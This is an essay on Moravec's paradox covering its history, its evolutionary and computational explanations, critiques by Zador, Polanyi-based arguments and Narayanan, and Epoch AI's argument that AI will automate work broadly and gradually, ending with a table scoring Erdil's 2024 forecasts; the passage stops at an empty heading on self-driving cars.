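# Moravec's Paradox and the Last Work to Be Automated

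## What is Moravec's paradox, and what argument rests on it?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines have had more trouble with things people do effortlessly, such as seeing, walking and handling objects, than with things people find hard, such as chess and algebra. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who gave the idea its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving the world and moving through it.

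It has been easier to program a computer to choose chess moves than to build a robot that can move the pieces. To choose a move, a program starts from an exact list of which piece stands on which of the 64 squares. The rules fix every legal move, so the program can try millions of continuations, score them and pick the best. To pick up a knight, a robot has to find it in a camera image full of shadows and half-hidden pawns, judge its distance, lower its fingers between the neighbouring pieces and grip firmly enough to hold on. Moravec (1991) reported in *The Universal Robot* that two desk-sized computers built at Carnegie Mellon played among the world's hundred best, provided someone typed in the moves, while the robotics of the day could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better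 than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception, movement and everyday common sense.

Early AI researchers had not expected this. By 1965 their programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers, and many researchers assumed that vision and everyday reasoning would soon follow. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that year that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. Work on robots brought the first serious setback to that hope. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, could plan a route and push blocks around, but only in rooms its makers had furnished with large, plain shapes. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford University connected cameras and mechanical arms to their reasoning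 programs. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, Moravec recalled, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether.

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, had already written that computers do worst at what comes most naturally to people. He listed seeing, hearing, language and common-sense reasoning, a longer list than in the book. Others drew the same lesson in the following years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Most people can explain long division step by step, but they cannot say how they recognise a face, so a programmer has no procedure to copy. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, complained that the field had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging"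 and had left out tasks such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. In the 1980s he set out to build robots that sensed and acted without reasoning. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarised the lesson in 1994 as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

### Three claims under one name

People now use the name for three different claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

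Part of Moravec's paradox is a historical observation about which skills machines mastered and when. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, pointed out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at marking out each cat in a photograph. The pattern also holds within physical skills. In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says that robots can perform acrobatics that few people could manage, while picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult". So how hard a skill is for machines depends more on whether it takes people effort than on whether it is mental or physical.

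Another claim is that perception and movement are harder to copy than abstract thought because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them and perhaps a hundred thousand to work on abstract thought. A reader can accept the whole historical record and still doubt this explanation.

The claim that matters most for the future of work is the forecast that machines will also gain the skills they still lack in this order. Erdil derives a rule of thumb from the evolutionary account. If the best people far outperform the median person after the same amount of training, evolution has probably not optimised the skill much, and AI should acquire it early. He therefore expected early automation of software engineering, writing novels and music, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and the parts of senior management that can be done remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics,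 plumbers and surgeons to be automated late, but not that of teachers and pharmacists, who usually work in person but need little manual dexterity. Erdil called this picture speculative, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan denies that the paradox has any predictive power.

Language is an awkward case for the forecast. In 1978 Moravec put it among the natural skills at which computers were worst. In 2024 Erdil counted it as a new skill in evolutionary terms, and therefore found it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots. Both classifications are defensible, but a forecast needs a way to sort skills into old and new before the results are known. Moravec thought that more computing power would close the gap between computers and people in natural skills, and in 1991 he expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals to appear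 between 2000 and 2010.

### The argument about automation

In 2024 and 2025 Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, built the forecast into an argument about how AI will change the economy. They spread it over essays and interviews, but it comes down to four premises, the last of which doubles as the conclusion:

1. AI masters abstract reasoning before long-horizon agency, common sense and dexterity.
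2. Most work, including research, needs these late skills.
3. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gain from the tasks it can.
4. Automation therefore spreads across the economy over years, and does not start with a burst of AI research.

They were answering forecasts of a research-led takeoff, meaning a rapid acceleration that begins when AI automates AI research, before it automates most other work. In the purest version, a software-only intelligence explosion, AI keeps improving its own algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known story of this kind, and Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, cites it as an example of the views he rejects. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* also disputes a broader claim, made by Dario Amodei of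 Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, that faster science would be the main way AI benefits the world. The alternative is broad automation, in which AI takes over ordinary work across the whole economy and growth comes mainly from that.

Premise 1 goes well beyond what Moravec wrote in 1988, because it adds long-horizon agency and common sense, which have nothing to do with eyes or hands. Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps over hours, days or months, noticing and correcting one's own errors. Common sense is the background knowledge and judgement needed to act sensibly in a case nobody described in advance. Of the three skills in the premise, only dexterity, the skilled handling of varied objects, clearly belongs to the original paradox.

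The evidence for the addition came from the agents of early 2025. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a recorded conversation about when AI will match people across the board (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), Erdil describes Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude could have told any player how to get out of the Mount Moon cave, since the internet is full of walkthroughs, yet it wandered there for two or three days. Barnett had watched a web-browsing agent circle the same page because it did not work out which button led to the next one. Over the same five years, Erdil says, models had gone from the bottom of the human range to the top in competitive programming. These are anecdotes about systems more than a year and a half old, and agents have changed a great deal since.

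Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu on his podcast in April 2025, used the paradox's own logic to object to their argument. No animal can book a flight, he argued, and making a long plan and sticking to it seems to be what separates people from other animals. So the skill ought to be recent, and AI should acquire it soon. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture gave them far better material to learn from. The exchange did not settle whether agency is new. If it is, the evolutionary account gives no reason to expect AI to acquire it late, and premise 1 has to rest on direct measurements of how long a computer task AI can complete alone, how sensibly it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and how well robots handle objects.

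Premise 2 concerns what jobs consist of. Erdil's example to Patel was the travel agent, who books flights but spends most of the working day on other tasks, so flight-booking software does not replace the agent. These other tasks vary by job. Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer, from anywhere. It requires agency and common sense but no hands. Physical work requires a human or robotic body at a particular place.

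Epoch AI reviewed the fourteen tasks that O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists for medical scientists. It judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, including writing papers and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. When Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of twelve research occupations in a similar way, the model also classed much of the work as needing either physical presence or complicated use of a computer.

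These labels are judgements, as the institute acknowledged for its own list, and medical science is a favourable example because it involves preparing tissue, which AI research does not. The AI researcher's job is the one that matters to a research-led takeoff, and since it requires little dexterity, the premise there depends mostly on agency and judgement. Erdil argues that real AI research involves enormous code bases and vague instructions, whereas the tests on which models do well consist of compact problems with a clear score. This also explains how he could place "the abstract reasoning parts" of AI research among the first things to be automated and still expect the researcher's whole job to be automated late. The main question in the dispute about automating AI research before other work is whether better agents will close that gap between the parts and the whole. For the economy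 at large, the matching dispute is whether remote or physical jobs will take longer to automate.

Premise 3 depends on bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks whose scarcity limits output however abundant the others become. For example, a laboratory whose AI writes every grant application in a minute still has to wait for its cell cultures to grow. Erdil argues that mathematics is one input into technological progress, which probably has hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it alone would not bring a flood of inventions. Epoch AI points out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without science accelerating dramatically. That history is evidence that bottlenecks exist, but only weak evidence of how strong they are, since people were still doing most of the remaining work. The institute acknowledged that it knew of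 no good estimate of their strength in AI research, where it matters most. How much a few remaining human tasks can hold back output is more a question for economics than for AI.

Premise 4 does not follow from the first three alone. Even if AI learned to do all the thinking in AI research, the institute argues, new algorithms would also come from experiments, which use compute, the processing power on which researchers train AI systems and test ideas. More compute requires building more chips, factories and power stations. An acceleration could therefore run for a while on better software, but would then stall until AI had spread through the chip industry and its suppliers. This spread of a working technology through firms, jobs and institutions is called diffusion, and it takes time. The premise therefore also needs evidence on how tightly construction and electricity limit the growth of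 AI, and on whether AI research can advance rapidly before the rest of the economy catches up.

Epoch AI also makes an argument that would hold even if AI could do research early. By its estimate, research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and employers spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Most of the value of automation would then lie in ordinary work. That claim is easier to defend than a claim about which work AI will automate first. AI could speed up its own development in a few laboratories first and still earn most of its revenue in offices and warehouses.

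Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu still expect AI to accelerate growth sharply once automation is broad, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. Epoch AI calls this process a "general automation explosion". If they are right, waves of job displacement and a marked shift in public opinion should come before any explosion in growth or technology, so people could check the prediction along the way. The three also have a stake in automation, because they left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up for automating work. Patel has disclosed that he is an investor in it.

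They also disagree about timing, which suggests that the premises constrain the order of events more than the dates. In the recorded conversation, Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for economic growth to stay above 5% a year, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. In his April 2025 essay, Erdil estimated that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He also called his arguments against a software-only explosion "not very strong" and gave a roughly 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

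## Why might easy-seeming skills be harder for machines?

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals with slightly better eyes or steadier legs tended to find more food, escape more predators and leave more offspring, so natural selection improved these skills over many generations. Abstract thought has had no comparable history. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called it "a new trick", and reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, people see and walk without effort because their brains contain superb machinery for it, most of which works unconsciously. They struggle with algebra because they have to do it with machinery that evolved for other purposes. Machines therefore have to meet a higher standard to match human vision than to match human algebra.

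*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) restates the account as a claim about human intelligence in general. People adapt very well to tasks that mattered for survival and badly to many others, so even Magnus Carlsen's chess is limited by a brain that evolved for other things.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

Moravec also tried to put numbers on the difference. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand its job and robot-vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Each fibre signals whether one small patch of the image contains an edge or a movement, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer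 instructions for one such detection. The retina therefore does the work of

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it works equally hard, matching it would take 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions a second.

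The same brain is very slow at arithmetic. Moravec estimated that a person does general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. A 500-MIPS computer, the kind AI researchers had by 1998, could therefore calculate at least 500 million times faster than a person, yet it had only half the computing power of a retina.

This gave Moravec a second explanation for the early history of AI. From 1960 to 1990 researchers moved to ever cheaper computers, so the typical AI program kept running at about 1 MIPS. That was enough to play a respectable game of checkers, which has a few dozen pieces and exact rules, or to track a white line on a mottled background. Following a road took about 100 MIPS. Finding objects in a cluttered bin took about 10,000 MIPS, so a 10-MIPS machine needed an hour to do it.

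Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, which he had based on the retina. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, roughly a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Kasparov played nearly as well as the machine, so if the estimate was right, he was applying about a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. Moravec thought this plausible for Kasparov, though for hardly anyone else, and counted it as support for his estimate.

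It is weak support, since any estimate of the brain's total power would have implied some efficiency for Kasparov, and nobody had measured that efficiency independently. The fraction also depends on the chess program. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) ran a much later program, Stockfish 8, through thousands of simulated games while limiting how many positions it could search. It reached Kasparov's rating at about 70 MIPS, the speed of a 1994 desktop processor. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov would then have been using less than a millionth of his brainpower. So the 1/30 mostly reflects how Deep Blue's programmers wrote their software. The result strengthens the broader claim that people are extremely inefficient at chess, but chess no longer confirms the estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain.

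Other methods give roughly similar figures. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because the rest of the brain may work differently and reproducing everything the retina does might take more computing than Moravec assumed. Estimates from the brain's mechanisms, which he trusted more, ran from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, and he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. He added that this would require the right software, which may be very hard to create.

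Moravec expected computers of this power to become cheap in the 2020s, and he thought hardware was holding AI back. In 1999 he said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some skills once they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Erdil estimates that one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, has about the raw processing power of a brain. It costs far more than the $1,000 Moravec had in mind, but plenty of laboratories own thousands of them and still cannot build a robot that uses its hands as well as a person does. Computing power is therefore not the whole explanation.

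### Erdil's version of the argument

Erdil looks for the rest of the explanation in how the brain learns, starting from the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil gives 400 megabytes, about half the correct figure, but his argument still holds, because the synapse strengths would take up more than 100,000 times the space in the genome.

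The genome therefore cannot contain a finished brain. Erdil concludes that it specifies the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that experience supplies the rest. In machine learning terms, evolution searched for good ways to design and train a network, and each person's life is a training run.

That lets him estimate how much computation the training takes. If a synapse does roughly one arithmetic operation each time it fires, and fires between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so the total is between 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

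Epoch AI attributes differences in performance between AI systems to compute, data and algorithms. Erdil applies the same division to brains. He estimates that the leading AI systems of late 2024 had already used at least as much compute as a human lifetime and far more data. If their algorithms had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman at every task. They were not, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. Its algorithms are clearly not better for every task, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them.

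The comparison of data is the weakest step in the argument. Language models read far more words than any person, but people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) puts the raw input from the eyes and ears at megabytes a second. Even one megabyte a second adds up to about a million gigabytes over thirty years, counting time asleep. Much of that is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it the brain uses. Still, people's advantage in tasks that depend on seeing and moving may come from their data as well as their algorithms, especially since robots have little recorded experience to learn from.

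Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be furthest ahead in skills that meet two criteria:

- The skill is old. Natural selection is slow, and even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread through a population in the laboratory.
- Doing it better has helped animals survive and reproduce. Otherwise selection has had little reason to improve it, however long it has existed.

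Perception and movement meet both criteria. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees fails the first because it evolved too recently. Erdil also has to assume that longer optimisation keeps producing better designs. If evolution had found the best possible eye early on, another hundred million years would not have improved it. His evidence for this assumption is that AI performs poorly at some old skills, which is nearly circular because that poor performance is what he wants to explain. He grants that this evidence is not decisive.

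Nobody can observe how strongly selection acted on a skill in the distant past, so Erdil uses the gap between average and outstanding performers as a proxy, which he calls one signal among many. Long, strong selection tends to spread the best versions of a trait to everyone, leaving little variation. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but Erdil thinks genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo everyone else, so a skill that nearly everyone has mastered looks easy. He argues that this is why people rank chess as harder than language, and language as harder than muscle control, when the true order is the reverse.

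Chess also shows that when people's skill varies widely, a machine can pass the weakest players long before the strongest. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI progress, dates the first chess program to play at even a very low human level to 1957 at the latest. Machines took another forty years to beat the world champion. Erdil's proxy may therefore be better at forecasting when AI becomes useful at a task than when it surpasses the best people.

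### What can a genome pass on?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same shortage of space in the genome. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he calculated that naming the target of one connection among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing all 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold. But the genome can hold short rules that specify large networks. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from such inherited wiring and not from clever learning.

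His evidence is how much animals can do before they have had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, although they have to learn whose face is whose.

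Erdil and Zador both accept that animals have instincts, but they differ over how much the genome passes on. Zador argues that animals learn in two nested loops, one across generations and one within each life, and that training an artificial network has to do the work of both. If evolution has already stored a good deal about faces, space and danger in the brain's wiring rules, Erdil's total of 10^23 to 10^25 operations counts only learning within a lifetime and leaves out what evolution extracted from the lives of quadrillions of animals. The brain's advantage might then come from inherited experience rather than a better way of learning.

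Under both versions, old skills are the hardest to copy, but the engineering solutions differ. If the brain's advantage is a better learning algorithm, one discovery could improve machines at many physical skills at once. If it is experience accumulated over hundreds of millions of years, machines need a substitute, such as vast amounts of recorded or simulated practice.

Zador's group later tested whether a small genome could pass on an ability ready-made. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 adjustable connections to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained a "genome", a much smaller network with about 2,000 parameters, to generate the large network's connections. A new network built from this genome recognised 94% of unfamiliar digits before any training of its own, against 10% for random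 guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, an untrained network built from a genome 92 times smaller than itself scored 76%, against 89% for the trained one.

So limited space in the genome does not by itself show that evolution passes on only an ability to learn. But the experiment differs greatly from biology. The compression for digits was 322-fold, while the gap between genome and brain is several-hundred-thousand-fold, and recognising digits is much simpler than stalking prey. On the photographs, the networks with an inherited start began from a higher score but then improved at the usual rate, so this kind of compression did not reproduce whatever lets children learn quickly from few examples.

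### Communication and athletes

Communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can talk. Erdil raises this counterexample himself and answers it with his second criterion. He argues that a good communicator gains little while the rest of the species communicates badly, so selection for the skill stayed weak until human culture took off.

That may be right, but it shows how much the account depends on judgements that nobody can check directly. Courtship is also a form of communication. Animals have always needed it to reproduce, and Zador lists courtship rituals among the complex behaviours that vertebrates inherit. Transmission speed is also a poor measure of social skill. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction on the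 peaks beside locomotion and hand-eye coordination. Communication can support the evolutionary account or count against it, depending on which part of communication one considers.

Athletes raise a problem for the proxy. Most people could never match an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however hard they trained, which would suggest that evolution has barely optimised movement. Defenders reply that gymnastics and basketball are recent inventions, so the comparison should be with walking and running. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary thirty-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. The same person would lose almost every chess game against a top player, even with 4.5 times as much thinking time.

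The reply is reasonable, but multiples of race time and multiples of thinking time in chess are different scales, and other units could change the result. Marathon times also depend heavily on the heart and lungs, whereas the hard part for robots is control. A fairer test would compare how reliably people pick up unfamiliar objects, which nearly all healthy adults do well.

The fact that nobody remembers learning to walk is not enough to explain why walking seems easier than chess. Infants do spend months falling over, but almost all of them learn to walk well in an ordinary childhood, while most people remain mediocre at chess even after years of lessons.

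### Does reasoning need the older machinery?

In the passage about the veneer, Moravec also wrote that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. If that were true of every reasoning system, machines could not become good at abstract work before they learned to perceive the world, which could undermine the forecast based on his evolutionary account.

His later view was less absolute. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec compared calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A clerk adding up figures uses little of the mind's depth and has to suppress the rest, including noise in the hall and worries about family. A machine can calculate without that depth, which is why Pascal's cogwheels could already add better than a person. Creative work and geometry use more of it. Mathematicians, for example, use their sense of shape and symmetry to guess what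 to prove. Moravec doubted that programs built around explicit reasoning would ever gain broad common sense, even when limited to words, and expected machines to gain it through perception.

Zador, too, thought the older abilities would have to come first. In 2019 he judged that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. He suggested aiming for the intelligence of a mouse, from which human intelligence might be a small step. Within a few years, language models learned fluent language from text without first gaining a mouse's abilities. They could do this without eyes or hands because people had already put much of what they knew from perception into words.

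Researchers disagree about whether the missing foundation still causes trouble. Children acquire simple abilities first and build on them, and *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) suggests that the lack of this foundation may explain why language models solve a complex problem and then fail when the conditions change. That explanation assumes that the models resemble people closely enough for the order of learning to matter, and the paper concedes that robust reasoning may be possible in quite different kinds of system. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can be intelligent without any physical intuition, and that it could in principle acquire such intuition without a body, though having one would make this much easier.

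Zador's comparison with flight suggests how both sides could be partly right. An aeroplane flies faster, higher and with more cargo than any bird, but it cannot dive into the water and catch a fish. Similarly, a machine might surpass people at writing proofs and programs without the older machinery, but lack the mix of abilities that most jobs require.

### Polanyi's paradox

Another explanation, which does not rely on evolution, is that people cannot fully describe how they do some things. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because a bookkeeper can write down every step, but a driver cannot do the same for driving in heavy traffic.

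Moravec recognised this obstacle and thought there was a second one. In *Ripples and Puddles* he observed that reasoning programs excel at "consciously explicable tasks", partly because nobody can observe unconscious processes. Those processes also handle billions of noisy signals, while conscious reasoning handles a few bits. Even with a complete description of how people see, programmers in the 1970s would therefore have lacked the computing power to use it.

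Moravec's and Polanyi's paradoxes overlap because most old skills are unconscious, but some tacit skills are new. Expert Go players often cannot say why a move is good, and Go is only a few thousand years old. Programmers could not write down that kind of judgement, but in 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned from large numbers of games, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Machine learning uses examples instead of instructions, so it largely removes Polanyi's obstacle where examples are plentiful. It does not remove evolution's head start, because a machine that learns from examples still has to make up for the better algorithms or the hundreds of millions of years of experience that humans inherit.

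The explanations also lead to different forecasts for office work. Autor thought computers had shrunk the middle of the job market by taking over routine clerical and production tasks, while sparing manual work at one end and work requiring intuition, creativity and persuasion at the other. Good judgement about a business or a piece of software is hard to put into rules, so Polanyi's paradox would protect managers and software engineers. Erdil counts much of their work as evolutionarily new and expects AI to take it over early. Under both explanations, plumbing would be automated late, because it is hard to describe and depends on very old skills.

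## Has the paradox predicted what AI learned next?

Moravec and Erdil both explained a pattern they could already see. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argues that nobody has ever checked whether the pattern also holds for tasks that weren't picked to illustrate it. He made this argument in early 2026 in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he co-writes. He thinks the paradox really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on.

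### The tasks researchers ignore

A proper test, Narayanan says, would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. If the paradox were true, the points would slope downwards. But the result depends on which tasks go into the sample. He sorts them into four groups, with examples like these:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
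|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web; choosing chess moves | Predicting hit songs or stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks every day that, like tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines, and nobody remarks on it. Tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices, see so little progress that serious researchers mostly leave them alone. The attention goes to tasks that are easy for only one of the two. Soccer is a good test for AI because people show that the skill is possible, and web search attracts investment because it makes people more productive. Anyone who looks only at these tasks will conclude that machines and people have opposite strengths.

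A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there were 400 tasks, 100 in each cell of the table, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines were uncorrelated. If researchers discussed 90 tasks from each of the two mismatched cells and only 10 from each of the others, the correlation among the discussed tasks would be −0.8, where −1 means exact opposites.

Narayanan's point is a good argument against the slogan but a weaker one against the forecast about jobs, which covers only tasks that employers still pay people to do. That excludes most tasks that are easy for machines, because computers already do them, and most tasks that nobody can do. The forecast is about the order in which machines will learn the remaining tasks. A fair test of it still requires someone to choose and rate the tasks before the results are known.

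### Vision and reasoning

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto made a breakthrough in computer vision with a neural network they entered in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Allowed five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Performance rose quickly over the next few years, and Narayanan observes that people stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind these networks in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but they had to wait for graphics chips (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once, and for someone to think of using them for AI.

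The paradox got the order right, since a computer beat the world chess champion fifteen years before the breakthrough in vision. It did not predict when that breakthrough would come or how fast progress would be. Narayanan thinks a similarly unpredicted breakthrough could happen in robotics, so he regards the paradox as false comfort for people who work with their hands. However, the breakthrough in vision fits Moravec's view better than Narayanan allows, because Moravec had blamed the shortage of computing power all along. It fits less well with the idea that matching an old skill requires algorithms as good as the ones evolution found.

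Narayanan also denies that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planning system that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs work only in closed domains, which are narrow and have a complete set of rules, and they break down in open ones such as law or scientific research. Reasoning in open domains takes common sense, which even believers in the paradox say is hard for machines. Narayanan accuses them of generalising from chess to running a company, and he blames this for predictions that AI will soon replace scientists and office workers. He admits that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough in reasoning could come at any time.

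### What did Newell call a myth?

Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Herbert Simon, is sometimes counted as an early critic of the paradox. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), published five years before Moravec's book, he used the word "myth" for the belief that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and that abilities people share with animals were very difficult.

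Newell was describing a quarrel between two groups of researchers. Between 1955 and 1965 one group, close to engineering, built systems that learned to recognise letters, speech and pictures. The other group, which became the AI community, wrote programs that proved theorems and played games, and considered recognition trivial by comparison. In Newell's account, this attitude gave rise to the myth that recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving an add-on.

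He did not argue that the belief was false, and he warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history. His own work was on problem-solving. Later in the chapter, he wrote that the early AI programs could not do the "presumably trivial tasks" that make up common sense, which is close to Moravec's observation. The chapter therefore supports Narayanan on one point, that people's ideas of what is easy depended partly on which tasks their group had chosen, but it is not evidence that seeing was as easy as algebra for machines.

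### Are the two kinds of difficulty unrelated?

In his December 2024 essay, Erdil argued that the same tasks should tend to be hard for people and machines, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on fundamentally similar principles. He thinks evolution hides this correlation because it has improved some human skills far more than others. He therefore rejected the milder conclusion that someone could draw from the four groups, that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated.

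If he is right, the correlation should reappear among skills of similar evolutionary age. Computer work offers some support, since AI agents fail more often at tasks that take a skilled person longer. This is why researchers can measure agents by the length of the tasks they complete. Within one kind of work, human effort is a fairly good guide to which tasks will be hard for machines, so the paradox matters only for comparisons between different kinds, such as programming and plumbing.

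### How have the forecasts of December 2024 done?

Erdil named occupations in that essay, so his forecasts can be compared with what has happened since. Because he gave an order but no dates, a forecast fails only if a task on his later list is automated before one on his earlier list.

| Forecast | Dated measure | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner: abstract parts of mathematics and research | Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4: about 5% in July 2025, 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026 | Right for problems with answers that a computer can check |
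| Sooner: software engineering | Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude: low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Right for writing code; the job remains |
| Sooner: novels, music and digital art | Image generation already among AI's main capabilities in March 2025 | Partly true when he wrote |
| Later: car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Robots still had trouble picking up a Coke can in 2026 | Right so far |

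FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the 97.6%. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and, in June 2026, published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. Faulty problems may have held down the early score, but they cannot explain most of a rise this large.

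The figures for code come from the companies themselves and count only code, while software engineers also decide what to build and whether it works. Anthropic published its figure in *When AI builds itself* (2026). In October 2024, two months before Erdil's essay, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Software was therefore a safe prediction, as was art, since image generators were already in wide use.

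Erdil's prediction about science was riskier. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that tasks requiring scientific skills were more likely to resist automation by language models. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued the reverse, because people have no highly efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning. Progress in mathematics has supported his view. Much of the rest of science happens in laboratories, where his view is harder to test.

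His forecast for management is almost impossible to score. He expected AI to make senior managers much more productive, but he expected people to keep the jobs for social and legal reasons. A company whose managers use AI heavily could look the same from outside, for years, as one whose managers barely use it.

The order has held for nearly two years, but most of it was easy to guess. Many people who had never heard of Moravec would have said in 2024 that chatbots would improve at mathematics and code before robots learned plumbing. A correct forecast is more impressive when other reasonable methods gave the opposite answer.

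### Self-driving cars

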